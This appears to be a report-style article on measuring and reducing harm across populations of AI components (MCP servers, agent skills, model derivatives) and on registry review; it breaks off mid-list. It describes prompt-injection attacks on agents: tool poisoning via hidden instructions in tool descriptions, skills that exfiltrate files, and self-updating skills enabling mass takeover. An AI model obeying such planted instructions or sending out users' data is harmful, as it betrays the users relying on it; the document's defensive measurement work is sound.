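# Monitoring the safety of populations of AI components

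## AI components, registries and the single-model approach to safety

Monitoring a population of AI components means tracking harm across all the separately published parts that people use to build AI systems. The more familiar practice of testing one AI model at a time is poorly suited to an assistant that combines the work of several authors who have never met, some of whom can change their work after people have started using it.

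In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bookkeeper at a small firm wants an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against the bank account and drafts payments. The assistant uses a Qwen base model that a freelance programmer fine-tuned, or trained further, on accounting documents and then published. Qwen is a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba releases with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the models' parameters and run them. A small program from a software company lets the model open the firm's mailbox, and another from a student lets it look up bank transactions. A retired accountant wrote the last component, a page of instructions for matching invoices to payments.

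Each of these is a *component*, a separately published part of an AI system. The two connecting programs are *MCP servers*, which offer tools to an AI application through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The page of instructions is an *agent skill*, a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads to do a task. Plugins (add-ons for a particular application) and whole agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out its own steps) are also components. Most components reach users through a *registry*, a service that lists or distributes them under stable names. Marketplaces and model hubs are registries. A *population* is all the components of a stated kind that are available or in use in a stated place and period, such as every server in the official MCP registry on 24 October 2026.

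### How the components work and who publishes them

The bookkeeper's model comes from Hugging Face, a model hub. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the hub stores models in version-controlled folders, so users can record exactly which version they took. The freelancer's model is a *derivative*, a model made from another one. Developers can make a derivative by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples), merging (combining the parameters of several models), quantizing (storing the parameters at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware) or adding an adapter (a small set of extra parameters that works on top of an unchanged base). Adapters make up 94,320 of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives listed in *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset of counts by base-model publisher.

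MCP is newer, introduced by Anthropic in late 2024. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official registry, describes how MCP works. The user's application puts each server's tool descriptions into the model's context, the model selects a tool, and the application executes the call. Text by the server's author is therefore in the model's input before the bookkeeper has asked for anything. Some servers are packages that the user installs, and these run with access to the user's files and credentials. Others are remote servers that run on the publisher's machine, and the user has only a web address.

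A skill can be even simpler. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical skill as a folder around a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent loads the instructions and follows them with its own privileges. The paper's example of a malicious skill, which needs no bundled code, summarizes spreadsheets, and its last step is to upload the spreadsheet to an outside address, supposedly to validate it.

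Large companies write few of these skills. A July 2026 crawl for *@skills* (2026) found 56,804 skill folders in public code repositories and identified 958 skills from 21 major providers, under 2% of the total. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers a sample of 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers on two marketplaces. On ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, publishers averaged 1.7 listings in the sample. The true average is probably higher, since a sample misses some of each publisher's listings, but a reviewer will often have little track record by which to judge a publisher. People also spread skills outside marketplaces by copying the folders. In *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skills from the code-hosting site GitHub, 50.5% of the files are exact copies of another file.

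### What single-model testing assumes

In the usual approach to AI safety testing, a developer chooses a named version of a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, publishes the results, and releases the model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call such evaluations common and valuable in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but note that most take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use.

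The approach has real strengths: other people can repeat the tests, and one organisation answers for the results. But it rests on three assumptions.

- **A fixed object.** The thing that people use is the thing that the developer tested.
- **A known developer.** An identifiable organisation built it, knows how, and can correct it.
- **A known configuration.** The tests used roughly the same instructions, tools and permissions that the model will have in use.

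Remote MCP servers break the assumption that the object being tested stays the same. The student who runs the bank server can change its code, and the bookkeeper's assistant will use the new code on its next request without anyone downloading or approving it. The registry might not show the change. Kraishan collected 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions (the descriptions of tools that the model works from) in any of them, because the registry's format has no place for them. It can also be hard to reach the same server twice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted the same 1,000 registry entries on 24 October and 24 November 2026, and the number they could not reach rose from 40 to 119, though some of those servers may only have been down that day. In October another 292 refused access without credentials, so an outside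 tester would have needed an account to examine them.

A downloaded model doesn't have this problem, because the file on the bookkeeper's disk doesn't change. But derivatives break the assumption of a known developer. Alibaba tested its own model but never saw the freelancer's version. The freelancer may have tested nothing, or only whether the model gets the accounts right. Some publishers make derivatives to undo what the original developer did. Around late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included a quantized Qwen image model with "Uncensored" in its name and 2.18 million downloads. Copied skills weaken the same assumption, because the person who shares a folder may not have written it. Older software registries have partial remedies, such as cryptographic signatures and records of where a release came from, but Kraishan describes these as largely absent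 from the MCP ecosystem.

The main difficulty with skills is configuration, because the same text can carry different capabilities in different deployments. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of ClawHub, distinguishes between what a skill's text declares, what the host application permits, and what happens when the agent acts. Suppose the accountant's skill includes the step "send unmatched invoices back to the supplier for confirmation". This step does nothing in an assistant without email, but it makes the bookkeeper's assistant send company documents to whatever address appears on the invoice, including a forged one. A reviewer who saw only the skill could reasonably have approved it.

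Configuration also matters for MCP servers. Under a revision of the protocol dated 28 July 2026, an application declares its capabilities with every request, and Wang and colleagues point out that a server can return different tools depending on that declaration. An unchanged server could therefore give a tester and a bookkeeper different tool lists. Plugins vary more. A plugin that updates itself can change just as a remote server can, though it runs inside a known application. A published agent can violate all three assumptions at once, since it may already contain a derivative model, remote tools and skills.

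One answer is to test the assembled assistant instead of its parts. This is good advice for the bookkeeper's firm, which then has a known configuration again until something changes. But there are too many possible combinations to test everyone's assistants this way. The official MCP registry held 49,562 records in October 2026, which allows about 1.2 billion different pairs of servers, not counting the choice of model or skills.

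### How large the populations are

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project opened its official registry in preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Three later counts of the registry used different rules. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, replayed 120 saved snapshots and counted active servers, Kraishan counted every distinct server in August, and Wang and colleagues counted latest-version records. Xiong and Zhang crawled ClawHub's listings in June and July 2026 and reconstructed the March total from creation dates and an archive. Yang and colleagues also crawled ClawHub, for a November 2026 paper. Hugging Face displays a running total of its models, and theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) gives figures for January and August.

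| Registry | Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | 30 April 2026 | 3,510 active servers | Bharti |
| | 28 July 2026 | 18,966 active servers | Bharti |
| | August 2026 | 21,643 servers | Kraishan |
| | 24 October 2026 | 49,562 latest-version records | Wang and colleagues |
| ClawHub | 20 March 2026 | 33,399 listings (reconstructed) | Xiong and Zhang |
| | 22 June 2026 | 65,175 listings | Xiong and Zhang |
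| | 14 July 2026 | 68,096 listings | Xiong and Zhang |
| | Paper of November 2026 | 85,130 skills crawled | Yang and colleagues |
| Hugging Face | January 2026 | 2.43 million models | theCUBE Research |
| | August 2026 | 2.96 million models | theCUBE Research |
| | About late October 2026 | 3,192,960 models | Hugging Face |

The MCP registry has grown fastest, expanding more than fivefold in 89 days on Bharti's consistent count. The October figure can't simply be added to that series, but Wang and colleagues provide a separate check on the pace. They retrieved publication histories for 991 of their 1,000 entries, and 581 of those had first appeared after an earlier study's survey in late August. So most of the remote servers in the October sample were at most about two months old, and a security audit from the summer would have missed them.

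Xiong and Zhang found that 63% of the ClawHub listings visible in June dated from March and April. Growth then slowed, from a net gain of roughly 340 listings a day between March and June to roughly 130 a day between late June and mid-July. Use is far more concentrated than publication, with the top 10% of skills accounting for 47% of all downloads.

Hugging Face is much larger but growing more slowly in relative terms. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models in 2025, and the total has since passed 3 million. The number of these that are derivatives of a given model is uncertain. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of August 2026 that put Qwen derivatives at 151,448, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day. In the same month, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gave Alibaba's own figure as more than 300,000. Skill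 counts are at least as uncertain. Yang and colleagues note that SkillsMP, another skill marketplace, indexes over four million skill files, almost fifty times the number they collected from ClawHub, but a count of files can include the same skill many times. Estimating what share of a population is unsafe requires first defining what counts as one member.

### What NIST's monitoring report covers

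The NIST report, numbered AI 800-4 and published in March 2026, is the US government's survey of how people monitor AI systems after release. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. The staff also reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring, which are easy to picture for the bookkeeper's assistant:

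- **Functionality:** whether it still matches invoices correctly.
- **Operational:** whether the service stays up.
- **Human factors:** whether its output is good and the bookkeeper can understand what it is doing.
- **Security:** where it is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows the relevant laws and rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** what it does to people's lives more widely.

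Rao and colleagues covered an AI system "and immediate interacting components" but left out the wider ecosystem, including how AI models spread, to keep the work tractable. That scope includes the two MCP servers in the bookkeeper's assistant but not the tens of thousands of others in the registry. The choice was defensible, given that workshop participants reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring even a single system, but it leaves a gap. If the bank server starts to misbehave, a monitor at the bookkeeper's firm might detect something odd in its own records, but it could not tell that forty other firms had noticed the same thing.

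Some participants had encountered this gap themselves and said they could not see what third-party applications did with their data. One described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Participants also asked who should do the monitoring, which the report lists among its open questions.

Other industries monitor large, changing populations of products from many makers, and methods from three of them may help with AI components. App stores review each app before listing it and can refuse harmful ones. Package registries, which distribute open-source code to programmers, take down malicious packages after publication and can warn the people who installed them. Drug regulators collect patients' and doctors' reports of suspected side effects and search them for harms too rare to have appeared in clinical trials.

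## Prevalence and harm: what it means to call a population safe

Someone who calls a registry safe could be making any of three claims:

- No component in the registry is unsafe.
- The registry's components cause harm at less than a stated rate, such as one wrong payment per 100,000 invoices.
- The operator finds unsafe components and withdraws them within a stated time, such as two days after publication.

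These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false. A registry full of malicious skills that nobody installs has a low harm rate. Malware that a registry removes within an hour can still do a lot of damage if it reaches a million people first.

A claim about how quickly harmful components are withdrawn depends on when the time is counted from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, reported 157 malicious skills to two registries, whose maintainers eventually removed them all. But for about three months, users had no way to tell those skills from harmless ones. A deadline counted from the report of a skill would exclude those three months.

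Fast withdrawal also lowers prevalence, the share of components that have a given defect at a given time. If ten malicious skills arrive every day and each stays up for 30 days, about 300 are available at any moment. If the operator removes each one after two days, the number falls to about 20, even though attackers publish as much as before.

### Why nobody can show that every component is safe

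An inspector may be able to show that no component in a small, closed set is unsafe. The bookkeeper's firm could pay an engineer to inspect its two servers and its skill, and then freeze their versions. In a large open registry, an inspector can't even obtain all the code. Kraishan tried to collect source code for all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and succeeded for 14,353, about two thirds. Another 2,548 servers pointed to code repositories that no longer existed.

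An inspection that finds no defects also doesn't prove that the population has none. If an inspector checks *n* randomly chosen components with a perfect detector and finds no defects, the true prevalence could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), a result known as the rule of three. Kraishan found no server with hidden instructions in its tool descriptions among the 14,353, and used a similar formula to calculate an upper limit of 0.027%. At that limit, a registry of 21,643 servers could still contain about six with hidden instructions. The limit reaches zero only if the inspector checks every server with a detector that never misses, and no such detector exists.

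The population also changes during inspection. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security scan of MCP servers on the public internet, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared between two runs about 72 hours apart. So a registry can't reasonably promise that it contains nothing unsafe, and it is more useful to ask how much harm its components do.

### Expected harm

To compare very different components, we can calculate their expected harm, the average loss over many imagined repeats of the same period:

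*expected harm = sum over all components of (exposure × probability of failure × severity)*

Exposure is how much people use a component, such as the number of tasks it handles in a month. The probability of failure is the chance that one use goes wrong, and severity is the average loss when it does. Suppose the bookkeeper's bank server handles 2,000 lookups a month, returns a wrong balance once in 10,000 lookups, and each wrong balance costs the firm $50. Its expected harm is $10 a month.

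Prevalence counts every component once, however many people use it, so a registry with lower prevalence can cause more harm. Suppose two registries have 10,000 components each. Registry A has 100 unsafe components with 10 installs each. Registry B has 10 unsafe components, one with 100,000 installs and the other nine with 10 each. Each unsafe install has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each month, and each failure costs $500.

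| | Registry A | Registry B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe components | 100 | 10 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 0.1% |
| Installs of unsafe components | 1,000 | 100,090 |
| Expected failures per month | 1 | about 100 |
| Expected harm per month | $500 | about $50,000 |

Registry B has a tenth of the prevalence and about a hundred times the expected harm.

Use of real registries is concentrated too, so it matters a great deal whether the popular components are the safe ones. The evidence is mixed. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and its number of suspected weaknesses. But the most popular tenth of servers had the lowest share of high-severity findings, at 7.5%, and the second-least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6%. Popular servers also tend to contain more code, which gives a scanner more to find.

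The gap looks wider among skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, found critical issues in 13.4% of the skills on ClawHub and in none of the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. The report still advises against using popularity as a guide to safety, because publishers can inflate download counts. Several malicious skills had large counts before their removal.

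The other two terms are harder to estimate. Kraishan gives each server a severity score, with five points for each class of high-severity weakness it has, three for medium and one for low. The score is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but it leaves out exposure and probability, and nobody has measured whether a high-severity weakness does five times the damage of a low-severity one.

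The probability of causing harm varies most between components with mistakes and those built to attack. A server with a security hole only causes harm if somebody finds and uses the hole, while a skill designed to steal passwords may do so nearly every time it runs. Suppose that 7% of components have a weakness that causes harm once in 10,000 uses, and that 0.2% are malicious and cause harm in half of their uses. If each component gets the same amount of use and the harms are equally severe, the malicious components do about 140 times as much harm as the weak ones. Malicious components may get less use than honest ones, but they would have to get far less for the two groups to do equal harm.

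### When one component outweighs the average

A common objection to averages of this kind is that a population can have a low average and still contain a single catastrophic component. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a plausible candidate. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, distributes a skill that runs unsupervised every few hours and downloads any new version of its instructions from the Moltbook website. Whoever controls the website could therefore take over the agents of all its users, who number 1.5 million according to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

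Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each month that somebody hostile takes over such a website, and that a takeover costs each user $100. The expected harm is $15,000 a month. Thirty unrelated failures of $500 each would add up to the same figure, so the formula treats the two cases as equal, but most people wouldn't. The small losses are easy to absorb and give some warning. The takeover costs $150 million at once, and the skill has a perfect record until it happens, so a registry judged by past losses would look excellent in almost every month.

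The standard reply is to keep using expected harm for ordinary losses and to set separate limits for severe ones. For example, a registry operator might require that the chance of any component causing a loss above $10 million stays below 1% a year. This deals with the objection in principle, but the operator can't use a clean record to show that the registry meets the limit. With 50,000 components, the average chance per component would have to be below 1 in 5 million a year. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 15 million component-years without a severe loss to demonstrate a rate that low, which would take this registry 300 years.

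Limiting severe harm therefore requires restricting what components can do. The bookkeeper's bank can require a person's approval for payments above a certain amount. A registry can reject skills that load new instructions from the web. These restrictions work even if everyone's estimate of the probability is wrong.

A cap of $1,000 per user still allows a total loss of $1.5 billion if one publisher can trigger 1.5 million copies at once, so there also has to be a limit on how many users a single change can reach. People install skills that fetch fresh instructions because they want up-to-date ones, so restricting these skills makes them less useful. The formula doesn't determine which harms are severe enough to justify the restrictions, so someone has to decide.

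### Measuring prevalence with an imperfect detector

To calculate expected harm or check the separate limits, we need to know which components are unsafe, or at least how many. With tens of thousands of components, that usually means running an automated scanner. But the share of components that a scanner flags isn't the prevalence. Rogan and Gladen (1978) similarly pointed out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the frequency of positive medical test results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

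The simplest adjustment uses the scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. A researcher estimates the precision by checking a sample of the alarms by hand, then multiplies it by the share of components flagged. If a scanner flags 10% of components and 60% of the checked alarms are correct, the corrected prevalence is 6%. This is a lower bound, because it removes the false alarms but doesn't add the unsafe components that the scanner missed. If the researcher also knows the scanner's sensitivity (the share of unsafe components that it flags), they can divide by it to account for the missed components. With a sensitivity of 80%, the estimate rises from 6% to 7.5%.

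The Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't require checking any alarms. It uses sensitivity together with specificity, the share of safe components that the scanner correctly leaves alone:

*true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

The scanner flags some unsafe components correctly (prevalence × sensitivity) and some safe components by mistake ((1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)). These two fractions add up to the fraction of all components flagged, and solving for prevalence gives the formula.

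Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkills*, built a scanner for malicious skills and tested it on 100 malicious and 100 benign ones. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the benign ones, so its sensitivity was 0.92 and its specificity 0.95. In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, such a scanner would flag 92 malicious skills and 495 benign ones. The flagged share would be 5.87%, almost six times the true prevalence. The formula recovers the true prevalence, since (0.0587 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01.

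Only 16% of the scanner's alarms are correct in this example, compared with 95% for the same scanner in the test, because malicious skills are much rarer here. HealthKnowledge, a public-health teaching site, explains that precision depends on prevalence while sensitivity and specificity don't. That seems to favour the Rogan-Gladen formula, because a researcher could measure a scanner's sensitivity and specificity once and use them everywhere.

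In practice, error rates measured in a test don't transfer so well. Wang and colleagues ran the MalSkills scanner on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620 (0.41%). Putting that share into the formula with the test results gives a prevalence of about −5%. Ausvet, which offers an online calculator for the formula, explains that a result below zero means the assumed sensitivity and specificity are inconsistent with the data. If the scanner had wrongly flagged 5% of benign skills, as it did in the test, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms, but it raised only 620 alarms in total. The benign skills in the test probably looked more suspicious than ordinary skills do.

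Checking by hand in the population itself avoids this problem if the sample is good. Wang and colleagues reviewed all 620 alarms and confirmed 400, a precision of 65%. Precision varied widely between registries. On ClawHub, 230 of 252 alarms were correct, but on Skills Directory only 25 of 97 were.

### The August 2026 census of MCP servers

Kraishan's census shows how much a hand check can change the result. The scanner searched the code of the 14,353 servers for 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. It flagged 2,183 servers, of which 1,599 (11.14% of all servers scanned) had at least one weakness in a high-severity class.

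Kraishan then labelled 414 items by hand. Of these, 294 were alarms, 42 from each of the seven classes in which the scanner had found anything. The other 120 were files without alarms, which Kraishan included to see what the scanner had missed. Of the 294 alarms, 165 were correct, a pooled precision of 0.56.

Kraishan corrected each class by its own precision rather than multiplying 11.14% by the pooled figure of 0.56, which would give 6.2%. The pooled figure gives equal weight to every class, including rare ones and ones that aren't high-severity.

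| High-severity class | Servers flagged | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure (weak or missing checks on who can connect) | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Token passthrough (the server forwards a user's credential to another service) | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Command injection (outside input can run as a system command) | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
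| Tool poisoning (a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model) | 0 | 0% | none to check | none |

The corrected figures add up to 7.55%, which Kraishan reports as roughly 7.6%. The sum slightly overcounts the affected servers, because a few have more than one weakness.

The 7.6% estimate is still quite uncertain. One person did all the labelling and treated undecidable cases as false alarms, which lowers the estimate. The scanner also missed real weaknesses in two of the 120 files without alarms, a miss rate of 1.7% per file. Kraishan calls this small, but the census covered about 19 files per repository, so if misses were spread evenly, roughly a quarter of repositories would contain one. Two cases are far too few to support that number, and weaknesses probably cluster in the same repositories, but the true prevalence could be well above 7.6%.

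Kraishan couldn't scan a third of the registry, which is a larger gap. The prevalence for the whole registry would be about 5% if none of those servers had a high-severity weakness, and about 39% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the scan can't rule out either one. Kraishan also didn't run the servers or try to break into them, so 7.6% is the prevalence of apparent weaknesses, not of harm.

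Other counts of weaknesses in MCP servers are much higher. The security company Securin reports command injection in 70% of the servers it scanned, nearly 400 times Kraishan's corrected figure. Different samples of servers could hardly produce a gap that large, so most of it probably comes from what each scanner counts as command injection and how many of its alarms are false. In Kraishan's hand check, 35 of the 42 command injection alarms were false, so an unchecked count of this weakness is poor evidence of how common it is.

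A high figure can also be correct but measure something different. *Exposed by Design* found that 91.8% of the servers it audited had no OAuth, a common standard for authorizing access, while the census flagged 9.57% for unauthenticated exposure. *Exposed by Design* covers live servers on the public internet, whereas the census includes many that run only on a user's own machine. A server without OAuth can also still require a password or a key.

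### Why counts of unsafe skills disagree

Three studies from early 2026 tried to establish how many agent skills are malicious, and their results differ by a factor of twelve.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills with a combination of fixed rules and language models. They found at least one critical issue, such as hidden instructions, malicious code or suspicious downloads, in 534 skills. They confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious.

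Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. Their scanner picked out 4,287 candidates, which they ran in isolated containers baited with fake passwords and keys. They recorded what each skill did for up to 60 seconds, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then examined those and agreed that 157 were malicious.

| Study | Skills | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Confirmed share |
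|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 534 (critical issues) | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 (candidates) | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues (MalSkills) | 150,108 | 620 | 400 | 0.27% |

Some of the confusion in this area comes from mixing up vulnerable and malicious components. A vulnerable skill has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, though its author may be honest, whereas a malicious skill is meant to do harm. The 13.4% of skills with critical issues and the 1.9% confirmed as malicious come from the same scan, and a headline could use either figure. Numbers can also change meaning when other researchers cite them. Wang and colleagues write that Snyk documented 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub, but in Snyk's report 1,467 is the number of skills with an issue below the critical level, and 76 skills were confirmed as malicious.

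The confirmed figures are all lower bounds, and some are further below the true prevalence than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ran out of time to review everything they had flagged. Liu and colleagues confirmed a skill only if it misbehaved within a minute, and later re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed. About 1.9% of the sample were missed attacks, which suggests nearly 80 more in total and a prevalence of about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't gone off in the test. If all such candidates were hostile, the prevalence would be around 4%, but many may be harmless and nobody has checked.

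Measured prevalence also depends on how a study treats duplicates. Wang and colleagues removed copies before counting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted each combination of author and skill name once, so a malicious skill that its author republished under a new name counted again. An estimate of a user's chance of picking a bad skill should include copies, because the user might install any of them, but an estimate of how many different attacks a scanner has to recognize should leave them out.

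Many of the malicious skills also come from the same few publishers. In Liu and colleagues' study, a single publisher who imitated well-known brands published 85 of the 157. Without that publisher, the prevalence falls from 0.16% to 0.07%. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found even more concentration among 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub. Two accounts had published 569 of them (81%), and 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

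The prevalence of malicious skills can change suddenly for reasons that have little to do with a registry's security. Banning two accounts would remove most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues found, but it wouldn't make the registry any better at catching the next campaign. Ordinary confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat each skill as independent evidence even when many come from the same account.

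Campaigns also distort measurements of scanners, because a scanner's sensitivity depends on which malicious skills it is tested on, even if it may not depend on how common they are. To cover attacks that are rare on ClawHub, Guo and colleagues generated another 3,214 malicious skills and confirmed in a sandbox that they worked. The measured sensitivity of VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, shifted by 66 percentage points depending on whether they used only the skills found in the wild. If a prevalence estimate divides by sensitivity, a shift that large changes the estimate by a factor of at least 2.9, because sensitivity can't exceed 100%.

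Finally, each figure applies only to the date when the data were collected. When Liu and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills. Dividing the original 157 malicious skills by the new total would give a prevalence of 0.013%, but this would be meaningless because nobody had examined the new skills. The share of malicious skills in open registries in early 2026 was probably somewhere between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

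### The conflict over tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is the best-known attack specific to MCP. An attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description, such as an instruction to read a password file before every task. Two studies appear to disagree about how common it is. The abstract of *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, while Kraishan found none in 14,353.

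Hasan and colleagues' scan for tool poisoning flagged four servers, though a reader of the abstract might conclude that about 100 were poisoned. They collected 1,899 servers but dropped those with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, which left 583. The scanner needed a laborious setup for each server, so they drew a random sample of 83, and the scan worked on 73. The four "potential" cases are 5.5% of those 73. Even if all four are real, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%. Later work has repeated the 5.5% figure without the smaller denominator. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, presents it as a finding about 1,899 servers.

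Kraishan found no tool poisoning in 13,051 repositories, but the patterns for detecting it work on tool descriptions, and the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of those repositories. Using that number as the denominator raises the upper limit on prevalence from 0.027% to about 0.09%. The patterns also match fairly obvious wording, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or to hide something from the user, and Kraishan acknowledges that they would miss disguised instructions.

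Even so, the zero is hard to reconcile with 5.5%. At that rate, about 230 of the 4,238 repositories would be poisoned, and patterns that caught only one in ten would still have found more than 20. The populations were different, since Hasan and colleagues collected theirs from GitHub in March 2025, but other scans also point to a low rate. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, gathered 67,057 servers from six registries, scanned those from four of them, and found 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions. The blog NorthEcho reports a scan of 1,139 servers that flagged seven for tool poisoning, none of which was confirmed when checked by hand. If the four alarms in Hasan and colleagues' sample were similarly unreliable, the true number there could easily be zero.

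The 5.5% figure is therefore not a usable estimate of how common tool poisoning is. Openly worded tool poisoning probably affects well under 1% of public MCP servers. Nobody has measured how common disguised tool poisoning is, and a competent attacker would have good reason to use it.

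## Review before publication

A registry can lower the prevalence of unsafe components by checking each one before listing it. This is called *admission review*, and its great advantage over later removal is that a malicious skill that never gets listed has no users to harm. "Review" covers four rather different tasks, though, and few registries do all of them:

- **Identifying the publisher:** finding out who is uploading the component, and whether they are who they claim to be.
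- **Detecting malware:** looking for code or instructions that are meant to harm the user.
- **Checking requested permissions:** comparing the access that the component asks for with what its stated purpose needs.
- **Testing behaviour:** running the component and watching what it does.

A component can pass some of these checks and fail others. The student who wrote the bookkeeper's bank server is identifiable and had no bad intentions, and the server contains no malware. If the server requests permission to make payments when it only needs to look up transactions, a permission check should stop it. If it sometimes returns the wrong balance, only a test of its behaviour would reveal the error.

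### How Apple and Google review apps

Apple has run its App Store since 2008 and reviews every app and every update. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes how software looks for malicious patterns, similarities between apps and suspicious changes in updates, so that human reviewers can concentrate on the difficult cases. Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on each app in its Play store, rechecks apps after publication, and gives its human reviewers generative AI models to help find malicious patterns.

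The figures for Apple below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, and those for Google from its own annual summary.

| 2025 | Apple | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | not given |
| Rejected or blocked | 2,093,244 submissions | over 1.75 million apps |
| Removed after publication | 166,899 apps | not given |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | more than 80,000 |

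Apple rejected 23% of submissions, but most of those rejections had little to do with security. About 1.35 million involved Apple's performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished apps. Only 151,159 involved the safety rules, which include rules about sexual content and users' posts. Apple also removed apps for a mix of reasons, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 because they were outdated.

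Neither company's figures show how many harmful apps got through. A store that rejects 2 million submissions could have approved ten harmful apps or ten thousand, and the only way to find out is to thoroughly examine a random sample of approved apps. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that some do get through, and that Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 that had turned fraudulent after approval.

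Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The news site heise online reports that Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024, so the 2025 figure was about a quarter lower. Google says the number fell because its defences discourage attackers from trying. That may be true, but the number would also fall if Google's reviewers missed more of the apps they should block.

### Alexa skills and ChatGPT plugins

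Add-ons for AI assistants have a shorter history of review. Amazon opened its voice assistant Alexa to outside developers in 2015. Alexa's add-ons, called skills, resembled today's remote MCP servers because the store held a description while the code ran on a server the developer controlled. Before listing a skill, Amazon checked that it worked as described, that it followed rules on content and brand names, and that its server met security requirements. If the skill asked for sensitive data, it also needed a working link to a privacy policy.

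In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues studied 90,194 skills from seven national stores and found gaps in most of these checks. A developer could publish under any company's name. About 23.3% of the skills that requested sensitive data had privacy policies that didn't fully disclose what the skills collected. Amazon checked only that the link to the policy worked. Approval also didn't cover later changes to the developer's server. The study looked for skills that imitated other skills' names but found no substantial abuse. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, Amazon confirmed some of the problems and said it was working on them.

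OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 and reviewed them before listing them in its store. Plugins had to use encrypted connections, for example, and ask for confirmation before changing a user's data. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 plugins from June 2023 and found many that could have harmed users, though it stressed that the cause might be bugs or poor practice rather than malice. It called OpenAI's review process "frail", partly because of anecdotal evidence that OpenAI didn't fully enforce its rules.

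OpenAI shut down ChatGPT plugins in April 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks them as the safest of the three main ways to extend an assistant, ahead of MCP servers and agent skills. Every plugin had to pass automated and human checks, and it could only perform the operations it had declared. The ranking can hold even if OpenAI's reviewers missed a lot, because a plugin ran on its developer's server and had no access to the user's files, so a reviewer's mistake did less damage than it would with a skill.

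### ClawHub's review pipeline

In February 2026, OpenClaw published skills on ClawHub first and scanned them afterwards. Suspicious skills stayed available with a warning, and only those that the scan judged malicious became unavailable. ClawHub now holds each release back until the checks finish. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing* and OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the process works as follows:

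1. **Account check.** Anyone can upload, provided that their GitHub account is old enough.
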